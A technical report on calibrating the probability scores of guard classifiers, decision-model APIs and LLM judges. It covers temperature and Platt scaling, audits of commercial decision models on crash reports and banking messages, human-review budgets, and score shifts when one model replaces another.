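| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
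| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

The ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With about 700 test items, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 3% by chance, so for most of the models there may be little measurable error left. These reductions are much larger than those Liu and colleagues got from a borrowed temperature. The two studies used different models, so the source of the development data may not be the only reason. Hu did not fit temperatures for the four guard models in the benchmark, which had average ECEs between 7.6% and 17.8% without correction.

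Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 11.8% after scaling, apparently because its logits were too high as well as too extreme, and a temperature can correct only the extremeness. The model flagged 85% of the harmless items and 92% of the harmful ones. Only about 52% of the items it flagged were harmful, compared with about 34% of those it did not flag. The offset in Platt scaling would probably have removed some of the remaining error, but Hu did not test it.

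### Choosing cases for human review

With only two options, temperature scaling didn't change the models' decisions or the order of the items by confidence, so a team that sends the half with the lowest confidence to reviewers would send the same items either way. Hu found that this kind of review reduced the average error rate on the automated half from 26% to 15%, but temperature scaling did not contribute to the reduction.

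How much review helps depends on how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B had the same ECE before scaling, so a team choosing between them by ECE would have no reason to prefer Qwen. But reviewing the less confident half of each model's answers cut Qwen's error rate by two thirds, to 4.4%, and OLMo's by less than a quarter, to 24.7%.

Scaling does matter if the team uses a fixed threshold instead of a fixed share. For example, the team might send every item with a confidence below 90% to a reviewer. At Gemma's temperature of 6.2, a raw confidence of 99% becomes 68%, so an item the model used to decide alone now goes to a reviewer. Only items with a raw confidence above about 99.9999% stay automated. The team may need many more reviewers than it planned, but it will know that the automated decisions are about as reliable as their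 confidence suggests. Scaling can also reorder a queue sorted by expected loss, as in the earlier example of messages at 10% and 50%.

Hu measured each model's confidence in two ways, by reading the logits and by asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The results show the same difference between calibration and ranking. The stated confidence was better calibrated for all six models. For OLMo, its ECE was 4.0%, compared with 12.7% for the confidence from the logits. But the confidence from the logits was better at identifying mistakes for all six. A team with access to the logits should probably use them and fit a temperature to repair the calibration.

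A cascade can escalate to a second model instead of a person. In *SAFELENS*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) describe a video moderation system in which a fast classifier decides videos when it is at least 90% confident and passes the rest to a slower model. They chose the threshold from a table of results on development data, without fitting a temperature. At the 90% threshold, the fast classifier handled 67% of the videos and classified 95% of those correctly. The ECE was 5.4%, so its confidence was already reasonably close to its accuracy.

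Escalation is useful only if the second stage is more accurate than the first on the cases it receives. On the development videos, the fast classifier and the slow model had almost the same average accuracy, 82.0% and 81.9%. Raising the threshold from 60% to 90% made the system about four times slower without making it more accurate. On the AI-generated test videos, the full system reached 76.7%, compared with 73.1% for the fast classifier alone. Measuring the first stage's calibration would not have predicted this difference.

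### Guards that reason first

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared one of these with ResponseGuard, a smaller guard that reads the request, the response and any image and directly returns a probability. ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. Na does not state which data were used to fit the temperature, so the 1.5% may be optimistic.

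Rescaling can't fix one problem with the reasoning guard, which is that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. Cases that share a score of 1 still share a score after rescaling, so no threshold can separate the doubtful ones from the clear ones. When Na allowed false positives on only 1% of harmless cases, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. A Mistral model shows a similar collapse in one of the model-replacement experiments described below.

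A likely explanation is that the written reasoning settles the answer before the guard gives its verdict, so the probability of the verdict reflects only whether it agrees with the preceding text. Running the guard several times and counting the verdicts would not do much to recover a graded score here. When Na had the guard reason afresh about the same text case, the verdict changed only 2.5% of the time, so most cases would still score 0 or 1.

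Na tested only one reasoning guard, and Safety-Flag includes a counterexample. Hu also ran a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering, which was wrong on 18.5% of the items and had an ECE of 10.9%. If all its scores had been 0 or 1, its ECE would have equalled its error rate, so some must have been less extreme. It was also much better calibrated than the original Llama model. Developers may also be able to prevent the problem in training. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports that adjusting the probabilities of the decision words during training reduced ECE by up to 9 points without a loss of accuracy.

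When ResponseGuard abstained on the half of the cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. As in Hu's experiment, this improvement comes from how the guard ranks cases by confidence, although Na also credits it to calibration.

ResponseGuard can also check an answer after every sentence while another model is still writing it, and stop the answer once the probability of harm reaches 50%. In this mode it interrupted 95% of the harmful answers, but also 28.5% of the harmless ones. Repeated checks give a harmless answer several chances to cross the threshold, so a low ECE on complete answers does little to predict how often the guard will cut off harmless ones. An operator using a guard this way should therefore choose the threshold from labelled answers that the guard has checked sentence by sentence.

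### From benchmarks to live traffic

These experiments give good evidence that temperature scaling can correct overconfidence on data similar to the development data. The messaging service differs from the benchmarks in ways the experiments did not test.

Harmful items are far more common in the benchmarks than in the service's traffic. About half of the Safety-Flag items are harmful, as are 12.7% of the requests in the mildest set that Liu and colleagues used, which is about 25 times the service's base rate. Even if temperature scaling perfectly calibrated a model on one of these benchmarks, the service would still need to apply the base-rate correction described earlier before using the probabilities.

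The ECEs for guards and language models are also based on the weaker definition of calibration, which covers only confidence in the chosen label, so an operator can't use them to check the 2% review threshold separately.

Live traffic also differs in content from Safety-Flag, which contains only English items without earlier conversation. The benchmarks have fixed labels, while platforms differ in how strictly they define harm. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues found that guards that do well under one level of strictness can do much worse under another. Minderer and colleagues tested a simpler change by fitting temperatures on clean photographs and then blurring, pixelating or otherwise degrading the test images. Calibration generally got worse as the damage increased, with or without temperature scaling, although the newest model designs were less affected.

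Across Hu's 20 splits, the temperature depended little on which items were in the development half. Hu used the same model and prompt throughout, so the splits can't show whether the temperature would suit a later version of the model. In a separate test, Hu swapped the letters of the two options, so that B meant "flag". Before the swap, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the items it should have flagged on a benchmark of everyday moral judgments and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. After the swap, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. The model's weights had not changed, and no temperature could have restored its earlier decisions.

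## Audits of decision models on sale

In autumn 2026 several companies began selling decision models, which, like Laya, return a probability and no free text. Hu and others could read the logits of the models they tested, but customers of these products usually see only the final probabilities. To check whether cases given a 10% probability turn out positive about 10% of the time, customers have to compare the outputs with labelled cases.

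### What the products return

TypeSafe released Jev in September. A customer sends text and a list of questions, and for each question Jev returns the probability that a statement is true, a choice among named options or a score on an ordered scale. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, promises "calibrated probabilities" with every answer and says that higher confidence means higher accuracy. The second claim is weaker because it concerns only the ranking of answers. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), TypeSafe's published tests compare Jev with the average answer of two larger models. Agreement with those models is poor evidence of calibration, since they may be miscalibrated themselves.

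OpenAI released its Decisions API in beta on 6 October and announced the general release on 22 October in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). The API is built with the language model GPT-6 Luna and offers the same three kinds of answer. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes the yes-or-no answer as an estimate of the probability that a condition is true, and customers can test that claim too.

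Customers already use these numbers to route work. Box, which stores business documents, classifies them with the Decisions API and sends cases with lower confidence to reviewers. Datadog, a monitoring company, scores the risk of commands that AI agents write. Almeida suggests using Jev as a guardrail and to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a language model's safeguards.

With each choice Jev also returns a number called "confidence", which is easy to mistake for a probability. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula for K options, where p is the probability of the top one:

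confidence = (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K).

With two options, a probability of 95% gives a confidence of 0.90, so an operator who means to block at a probability of 90% but sets that threshold on the confidence field will require 95%. Laya, the decision model that Khan and Misri recalibrated, also has a "confidence" field, but calculates it differently, from how concentrated the whole set of probabilities is. On questions where 69% of Laya's answers were right, its top probability averaged 72% and its "confidence" field averaged 47%.

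### Crash reports in Texas

Texas has about 5 million written police accounts of crashes from 2017 to 2025. Rafe and Das used Jev to find details often missing from the crash form's coded fields, such as a driver falling asleep. They used it to answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts, for about $30 in total.

Three people with graduate training in transport safety then labelled 400 of the accounts on the 16 yes-or-no questions, with at least two of them judging each case. They read the same instructions as Jev but did not see its answers, and they labelled what the account stated, even if something else had probably happened. After Rafe and Das dropped the cases that the labellers disagreed about or found unclear, 2,416 judgments remained.

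Jev classified the accounts well. At a threshold of 50%, about 90% of its flags were right, and it caught about 91% of the true cases. But its average probability was 4.8% and the true rate was 2.7%, so an office that added up the probabilities to count crash factors would overcount by about 80%.

The slope of 1.63 and intercept of −0.82 mean that stated probabilities below about 79% were too high and those above it were too low. Most of Jev's answers were close to 0%, so errors at the low end had the most effect on the average. If the messaging service had the same errors, its thresholds of 2% and 90% would correspond to stated probabilities of about 13% and 86%. A review threshold set at a stated 2% would then send reviewers many messages whose actual probability was below 2%.

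Rafe and Das fitted Platt scaling on half of the labelled accounts and measured the ECE on the other half, repeating this with 50 splits. The ECE fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069, and isotonic regression did equally well. They kept all the judgments about an account in the same half so that they never tested a calibration map on accounts used to fit it.

They also fitted a separate map to each of the 11 questions with at least 20 positive labels. Ten improved, and the median error fell from 0.026 to 0.003. The exception was mechanical defects, where Jev had missed 46% of the true cases. The other five questions had too few positive labels for separate maps, even though each person had spent about 3.4 hours labelling.

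Rafe and Das gave two general-purpose language models the same accounts and asked them to state probabilities.

| Model | F1 | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.908 | 0.0231 | 1.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.0282 | 2.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.0027 | 0.98 |

The most accurate model had the largest calibration error and the least accurate had the smallest. A customer therefore can't judge calibration from a model's accuracy, and a more accurate model still needs an audit.

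### The floor at 1%

Jev's yes-or-no probabilities came in steps of 0.01, which TypeSafe had not documented. The lowest probability among the 2.4 million answers that Rafe and Das examined was 0.01.

This floor makes calibration impossible for rare events. Let δ be the smallest probability above zero that a model returns, and w₀ the share of cases to which it gives exactly zero. Every other case gets at least δ, so the average probability is at least δ·(1 − w₀). A calibrated model's average equals the base rate ρ. If ρ is smaller than δ·(1 − w₀), the model can't be calibrated, and

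ECE ≥ δ·(1 − w₀) − ρ.

If the model never gave a probability below 1%, the probabilities for the messaging service's 100,000 daily messages would sum to at least 1,000, although only 500 messages are harmful. The ECE would be at least 0.005 however well the model ranked the messages. To be calibrated on this grid, the model would have to give a probability of exactly zero to at least half of the messages, and none of those could be harmful.

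In a more extreme case, Jev flagged 0.12% of the crash accounts as mentioning a pregnant person, but its average probability for that question was 1.18%. Accounts at the probability floor contributed 80% of that average. Over a year of Texas crashes, adding up the probabilities would give an estimate of about 6,600 mentions, while Jev would flag about 650.

A calibration map can correct the average by replacing 0.01 with the frequency measured at that score, but it can't restore differences that rounding has removed. If 95,000 of the day's messages share the score 0.01 and 100 of them are harmful, the service must treat all 95,000 alike. Scores in finer steps might have separated a message at 0.9% from one at 0.01%.

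Some products do return probabilities of zero. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked the Decisions API whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. Fitting Platt scaling to such outputs requires replacing the zeros, which can distort the fit, as it did for Laya.

### A budget for human review

Rafe and Das use the audit to calculate how many flagged records a person has to read. They don't set a target for the overall error rate, because only 2.7% of cases are positive and a system that flagged nothing would meet a 5% target without any review.

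Instead, they set a precision target: at least 90% of the flags they accept must be right. They rank the flagged records by probability and accept as many from the top as they can while meeting that target. Records with the same probability are either all accepted or all left for review. The review budget is the share of flags not accepted.

With calibrated probabilities, an operator can forecast this budget for new traffic before anyone labels it. Suppose the messaging service flags 400 messages in four groups of 100, with probabilities of 98%, 92%, 82% and 60%. The average probability is 95% for the first two groups, 91% for the first three and 83% for all four. The service can accept the 300 flags in the first three groups and still meet the target, so reviewers read the other 100 messages, or 25%.

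But a policy can meet a precision target without minimizing expected loss. With the losses used earlier, blocking a message with an 82% probability of harm has an expected loss of 3.6, while reviewing it has a loss of 2. The service can still block the third group and meet the target because the more certain groups raise the overall precision.

For the crash accounts, Rafe and Das measured precision directly from the labels, choosing the cut-off on one half and checking it on the other. Across all questions, people needed to read 0.8% of the flagged records. For individual questions, that share ranged from 0% to 72%. The highest was for wrong-way driving, where only 42% of Jev's flags were right. Reading 72% of those flagged records would mean about 5,700 reviews a year in Texas. If Jev was wrong on every case that Rafe and Das left out, the overall share would rise from 0.8% to 6.9%.

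The budget doesn't count missed cases. Flags for mechanical defects needed no review because 96% of them were right, even though Jev missed nearly half of the defects. A safety team would need a second budget for reading records below the flagging threshold.

Using the wrong labels could have made the calculation misleading. Rafe and Das repeated it for nine questions, treating the official crash codes as correct, and found that people would have had to read essentially every flag for eight of the questions. The codes often omit things that the written account states, so many correct flags counted as mistakes. Past moderation decisions and user reports may have similar gaps, so a service that audits a model against them could hire reviewers it doesn't need.

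### Overconfident at the bank

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports a test by the consultancy Verne that found errors in the other direction. Verne had Jev choose among 77 possible intents for questions from Banking77, a public dataset of bank customers' questions. Jev's average confidence was 88.1%, but only 79.5% of its answers were right.

Jev's confidence was miscalibrated mostly in the middle of the scale. It gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right. Fitting one temperature on 50 labels reduced the median ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 labels reduced it only to 0.058. A single temperature probably can't do much better, because it changes the top of the scale along with the middle.

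In 6.2% of the messages, Jev assigned the correct intent a probability of exactly zero. These messages account for about three in ten of its mistakes. No threshold on the other options can recover the right answer, and temperature scaling, which divides the logits, can't change a true zero. The crash audit found no zeros, but it used yes-or-no questions. Here the probability is split among 77 options, so small values may have been rounded to zero.

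Islam recommends choosing the threshold from measured precision. With a precision target of 95%, between 58% and 60% of the messages could be handled without a person. Khan and Misri cite a stricter test by Rafe and Das, in which Jev could decide 53% of intent questions on its own with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%.

Part of the difference between the crash and bank results may come from the kind of question. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found Jev slightly underconfident on single yes-or-no questions. When it answered a separate yes-or-no question about each of 28 emotions, it gave "yes" too much probability, because it answers each question separately and can't account for the fact that usually only one or two emotions apply. The crash audit also used many separate questions, and the average probability was too high.

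However, the same benchmark found that Jev's probabilities for choices were well calibrated, unlike Verne's, so the kind of question can't be the whole explanation. *TypedBench* (2026) also found that a model can be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, and recommends a separate correction for each. In its test on ticket priority, when too low a priority was penalised more heavily than too high a priority, using the two most accurate models' probabilities to minimise expected cost did worse than taking their top answers.

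### One product for every buyer

Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no correction by TypeSafe could calibrate Jev for every customer. Calibration depends on the population, but Jev gives the same probability to every customer who sends the same input and instructions. Suppose an accounting firm and a school both ask whether the message "Your invoice is attached" is spam. At the firm, 10% of such messages are spam, and at the school 80% are. Jev gives both the same probability, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

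The argument assumes that the input leaves out what distinguishes the two customers. A defender of Jev could reply that the firm and the school can describe themselves, the sender and the usual share of spam in the text they submit. A model that used this information correctly could give each the right probability. The benchmark's good results for choices also show that one product can be well calibrated on several datasets without a separate fit for each.

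There is evidence that Jev doesn't always use such information correctly. Molas cites an example in which Jev gave a fair coin a 92% probability of landing heads. In a test that Islam describes, Jev had to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 83%, and was right 19% of the time. Khan and Misri cite another study, in which the sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 100% by an average of 6.4 percentage points. A difference between populations can't explain these errors. Coins and dice are far from Jev's intended uses, though, so its errors on them are weak evidence of how large its errors are on ordinary messages.

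Molas and TypeSafe disagree less than the title of Molas's post suggests. Molas considers Jev useful without training data, trusts its ranking, and recommends fitting Platt scaling on a few hundred of the customer's own examples. TypeSafe's *Jev*, a post about a later version, tells customers to "always favor your own experimentation and evals". The claim that Jev ranks well is well supported, and good ranking is often enough for a fixed review queue. Customers should treat the claim that its probabilities are calibrated as a hypothesis until they have tested it. For the messaging service, where harm is rare, a few hundred random examples would be too few.

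### Thresholds, groups and the Laya recipe

Husain and Saha compared six decision models on 100 traces, which are records of what an AI application did. Each model's scores for traces with and without a failure overlapped, so every threshold misclassified some traces. They tuned a threshold for each model before comparing performance and cost. This is fairer than using 0.50 for every model, since the same score can mean different things in different models.

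A hundred traces are enough to reveal a badly placed threshold but not to check calibration closely. Even if all 100 had about the same score, the 95% margin around an observed frequency of 50% would be 10 percentage points either way. Tuning the threshold on so few examples can also mislead. Rafe and Das found an apparent improvement of 0.42 in F1 for a question about seat belts, but the question had only five positive labels and the best threshold kept changing between halves of the data. On the ten questions where the threshold was stable, tuning never improved F1 by as much as 0.05. Jev gave few accounts a probability between 30% and 70%, so moving the threshold within that range changed few decisions.

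For teams with more labels, Khan and Misri published a five-step recipe in November 2026, using Laya as the example:

1. Measure the calibration error separately for each group of questions.
2. Simulate how large the error would be by chance, which for a group of 25 questions can mean an ECE of up to about 0.20.
3. Fit one temperature to each group.
4. Check the fit on questions left out of it, including an entire dataset.
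5. Choose the thresholds for answering or escalating, and put them into use with the fitted temperatures.

The diagnosis revealed a fault in Laya itself. Its settings already included a temperature of 0.1 for questions with eleven or more options, which the software raised to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 doubles every logit and so increases confidence, but this was the group in which Laya was overconfident. Khan and Misri fitted temperatures of at least 2.25 to this group's output, which more than cancels the doubling.

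They then aimed for an error rate of 10% among the answers that Laya gave without human help.

| Method | Questions answered automatically | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities, one threshold | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| Recalibrated probabilities, one threshold | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| Original probabilities, one threshold per group | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Using a separate threshold for each group on the original probabilities did almost as well as recalibration. Most of the benefit came from treating the groups differently, which is consistent with the earlier argument that a team with fixed costs can tune its thresholds directly.

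Step 4 matters because the recipe worked less well on unfamiliar data. The average error across groups was 0.073 when Khan and Misri tested on random questions from the same pool, but 0.099 when they tested on a whole dataset left out of the fit. They repeated both tests on 33 versions of Laya, most of them retrained. Recalibration helped 31 versions on random questions but only 21 on a left-out dataset. Since the questions were synthetic, performance on a real service's messages could be worse.

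### How far an audit reaches

An audit with good labels can establish how large a product's errors were on one task and in which direction. It can't explain those errors when the maker keeps the design and training data private, as TypeSafe does. The crash and bank results also don't show how well Jev would do on threats or jailbreaks. People who send harmful messages may reword them until the score falls, which the writers of police reports have no reason to do.

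A model's outputs can vary slightly even within one version. *Typed Decision Models* cites a study in which 4 of 510 labels changed when researchers sent Jev the same requests again. An operator can therefore expect a few cases near a threshold to cross it without any update.

Every published study of Jev collected in *Typed Decision Models* that names a version used 1.13. When TypeSafe released version 1.14.0, it announced that the name "jev-latest" would point to the new version a week later, while customers could still request 1.13.0 by number. Rafe and Das had requested a fixed version and saved the version name returned with each answer so they could detect an unannounced change. They describe audits of commercial systems as perishable. Once "jev-latest" pointed to 1.14.0, a customer who copied their calibration map but requested "jev-latest" would be applying it to a version Rafe and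 Das had never tested.

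## Experiments that replace the model and keep the old settings

A temperature T, or a slope a and offset b, is fitted to one model's scores. When another model replaces that one, the old formula still returns numbers between 0 and 1, but they may no longer match how often messages are harmful.

Suppose the messaging service fitted T = 2 to its classifier, which made the probabilities correct. It then switches to a new version whose logits are twice as large for every message, but keeps T = 2 and the thresholds of 2% for review and 90% for blocking.

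| Old logit | Old model, T = 2 | New logit | New model, T = 2 | New model, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95%, block | 12 | 99.8%, block | 95%, block |
| 4 | 88%, review | 8 | 98%, block | 88%, review |
| 0 | 50%, review | 0 | 50%, review | 50%, review |
| −6 | 4.7%, review | −12 | 0.25%, allow | 4.7%, review |
| −10 | 0.7%, allow | −20 | 0.005%, allow | 0.7%, allow |

The messages with old logits of 4 and −6 both used to go to a reviewer. Now the service blocks the first and lets the second through without review. Their true chances of being harmful are still 88% and 4.7%, because the messages haven't changed. As in the earlier example of doubled logits, messages with a true probability between 2% and 12.5% go through without review. The service also blocks those between 75% and 90% without review.

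An accuracy test can't detect this, because every logit keeps its sign and every message therefore stays on the same side of 50%. AUROC doesn't change either. The operator would see a shorter review queue, since some messages move above its upper threshold and others fall below its lower one, and might mistake that for an improvement. Log loss on labelled messages would get worse, which would reveal the fault. Refitting the temperature gives T = 4 and restores every probability and decision.

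### What a refit can restore

The same repair works for any update that only shifts and stretches the scores. If the new score is s′ = m·s + c, with m positive, Platt scaling gives the old probabilities again with

a′ = a/m and b′ = b − a·c/m.

In the example, m = 2 and c = 0, so a falls from 1/2 to 1/4. An operator can estimate m and c without labels by scoring the same messages with both models. But this method only copies the old probabilities, including any errors in them. It is also inaccurate if the new model separates harmful messages from harmless ones better, because its probabilities should then be more extreme than the old model's. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous paper, then under review, which shows that no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated after every possible update.

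Many real updates seem to shift and stretch the scores. In their 18 main comparisons, Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts under the old model. After the update, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two of its old value in seven.

They then calculated what the rate would have been if the update had changed only the average and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. They had registered predictions about this calculation in advance for 63 comparisons, some at other layers of the same models. The calculation came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 57 of them, while a version that changed only the average did so in 46. In the 22 comparisons where the rate itself had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the counts were 17 and 9. The spread of the scores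 therefore matters as well as their average, and a few updates changed the rate in ways that neither explains.

The only large drop in the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught, from 74% to 37%, came when version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct replaced version 0.1. AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. Four late training steps on two other models changed the false-positive rate by less than a quarter. Shire and Kim measured error rates at a threshold, not calibration, but a calibration map depends on the same scores, so a similar shift in the scores would make it inaccurate too.

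### Three research judges and their successors

AUROC can stay nearly the same while many individual cases change rank. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) looks for such changes in LLM judges, language models that grade text against written criteria. Some automated research systems use these judges to choose between proposals.

Zhang and Yang used a fixed set of 348 proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already scored the proposals and identified their flaws. Three pairs of open-weight models then graded them: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. Both models in a pair saw the same proposals and instructions, so any difference in their scores came from the models or from random variation between runs.

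They describe a judge's score as

s = g(w·z + b),

where z is the judge's assessment on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, w is the weight it gives to each, b is a constant, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. A new version can change b, w or g, and the right response depends on which.

| What changes | What happens to the scores | What to do |
|---|---|---|
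| Origin (b) | They all move the same way and keep their order | Recalibrate |
| Order (w) | Some pairs of cases change places | Rescore the cases with the new model, or keep the old one |
| Resolution (g becomes nearly flat) | Most cases get the same score | Withhold the new model |

A change of origin is a level shift. When the order changes, two proposals with the same old score can get different new scores, so no function of the old score can produce both. When resolution is lost, the new scores lack the differences that a calibration map would need. The doubled logits in the messaging service correspond to a steeper g, which preserves the order and can be corrected by recalibration.

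Each of the three pairs mainly showed a different problem.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals, in standard deviations | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
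| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Qwen's update mostly shifted the zero point of its scoring scale. The new version was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike, and it also better separated sound proposals from flawed ones.

Gemma's average score hardly changed, but its ranking of the proposals changed considerably. Compared with its predecessor, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. This was probably an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores followed the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than the other five models' scores did. But a team that upgraded and kept its old cut-off would have selected different proposals.

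Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its average score had also risen, so someone who looked only at averages might have concluded that all the scores had shifted by a constant and tried to recalibrate. The fault was in how the model turned its assessments into scores. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones, which its predecessor had not done.

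That fault also depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the instructions raised the standard deviation of the new Mistral's scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old version's 0.94. On 48 pieces of computer code, half of them with bugs, the new Mistral was much more lenient than the old one but distinguished good code from bad almost as well. Its most common score made up only 31% of its answers there, so an operator who checked the update only on code would not have discovered the fault on proposals.

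Part of the turnover in the top 30% is chance, because a judge may score the same proposal differently the second time. When Mistral Small 3.1 graded the pool again, 38% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang compared the turnover between versions with the average turnover between two runs of the same version. Turnover between versions was higher by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, so by this measure Gemma's ranking changed most.

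The 93% is much better evidence of what went wrong than the 59% for Mistral. The 59% is also fragile because 86% of pairs are tied, so the tie-breaking rule largely decides which proposals reach the top 30%. Elsewhere, Zhang and Yang put the turnover for the three pairs at 34% to 52%.

### Why converting old scores did not work

Zhang and Yang tried to predict each new score from the old one. A straight line fitted to the whole pool reduced the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences by less than 8% for both models, from 1.14 points to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. More flexible monotone maps fitted on 40 proposals did no better. Isotonic regression gave an average error of 0.85 points for Qwen and 1.37 for Gemma, compared with 0.83 and 1.01 with no conversion.

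The Gemma result is stronger evidence than the Qwen result that the order had changed. When both Gemma versions graded the pool a second time, the differences between them were largely the same as before (correlation 0.81). For Qwen the correlation was only 0.25, so much of the difference the line did not account for was random variation, which no map could have predicted.

The choice of proposals for the fit also affected the result. Gemma 3 had scored every proposal in the original fitting set between 6 and 8. Because this range was so narrow, the fitted line had a slope of 2.5 and made the average gap between the versions many times larger. For the same reason, an operator who refits a calibration map after an update needs labelled cases across the whole range of scores.

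These experiments converted old scores into new ones, which is harder than what the messaging service has to do. The service scores each new message only with the new model, so it can fit a new map from those scores to the labels even if the new model ranks messages in a different order. But if the order changes, the service can't reduce labelling by adjusting the old map with m and c, and it needs to rescore any backlog of messages ranked by the old model.

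The newer models may have scored the proposals differently because they knew more about the research. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. This closed little of the gap, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 standard deviations or more. Adding irrelevant facts changed the scores at least as much, so the format of the prompt seems to have mattered more than the information in it.

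### Hosted models and the direction of the shift

Recalibration had a clearer benefit when Zhang and Yang compared two models that OpenAI serves to customers. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a test set of 48 proposals and by 0.73 on a pool of 220. With a pass mark of 6, the two versions disagreed about 12.5% of the test set and 33% of the pool, so the small set correctly showed that GPT-5.5 was stricter but understated the disagreement. An isotonic map fitted on the 48 proposals reduced disagreement on the pool to 19%.

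DeepSeek's larger V4 model, by contrast, was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the smaller one on the same 48 proposals. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer or larger judge will be stricter. It may not be more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. Zhang and Yang report that accuracy improved robustly only between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up.

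### Essay graders on a 1,000-point scale

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found similar shifts in models that grade student essays. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The twelve included five pairs of a model and its successor.

| Replacement | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
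| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

The largest shift was 13% of the scale. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen its pupils' average fall by 133 points even if they wrote equally well in both years. Correlation with the human scores rose slightly, and it would not have revealed the problem because it does not measure the level of the scores.

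Weighted kappa, a second common measure, fell from 0.36 to 0.25 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same as well. Kappa measures how closely the scores themselves agree, so it depends partly on their level. An accuracy check can therefore catch a shift if its measure depends on the level of the scores.

A more direct check is to have both versions score the same few essays and test whether the average difference is zero. Sunkavalli simulated this by repeatedly drawing small samples from the data. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions took about 100 essays. This check doesn't require human scores, but it does require scores from the old version. An operator who hasn't saved those may be unable to get them later,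 since providers can withdraw old models, as Sunkavalli's did with Sonnet 4 during the study.

A test of the average can also miss serious changes. Gemma 4 was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and even with 220 proposals the average difference could have been due to chance. Doubling every logit also leaves the average logit unchanged if it was zero. The operator should therefore also compare the spread of the scores and check the differences for high-scoring and low-scoring cases separately.

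An operator who has found a shift can easily correct the average. Sunkavalli recalibrated each version of Sonnet on 100 essays with human scores, which removed the spurious fall of 133 points and left an error of at most 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

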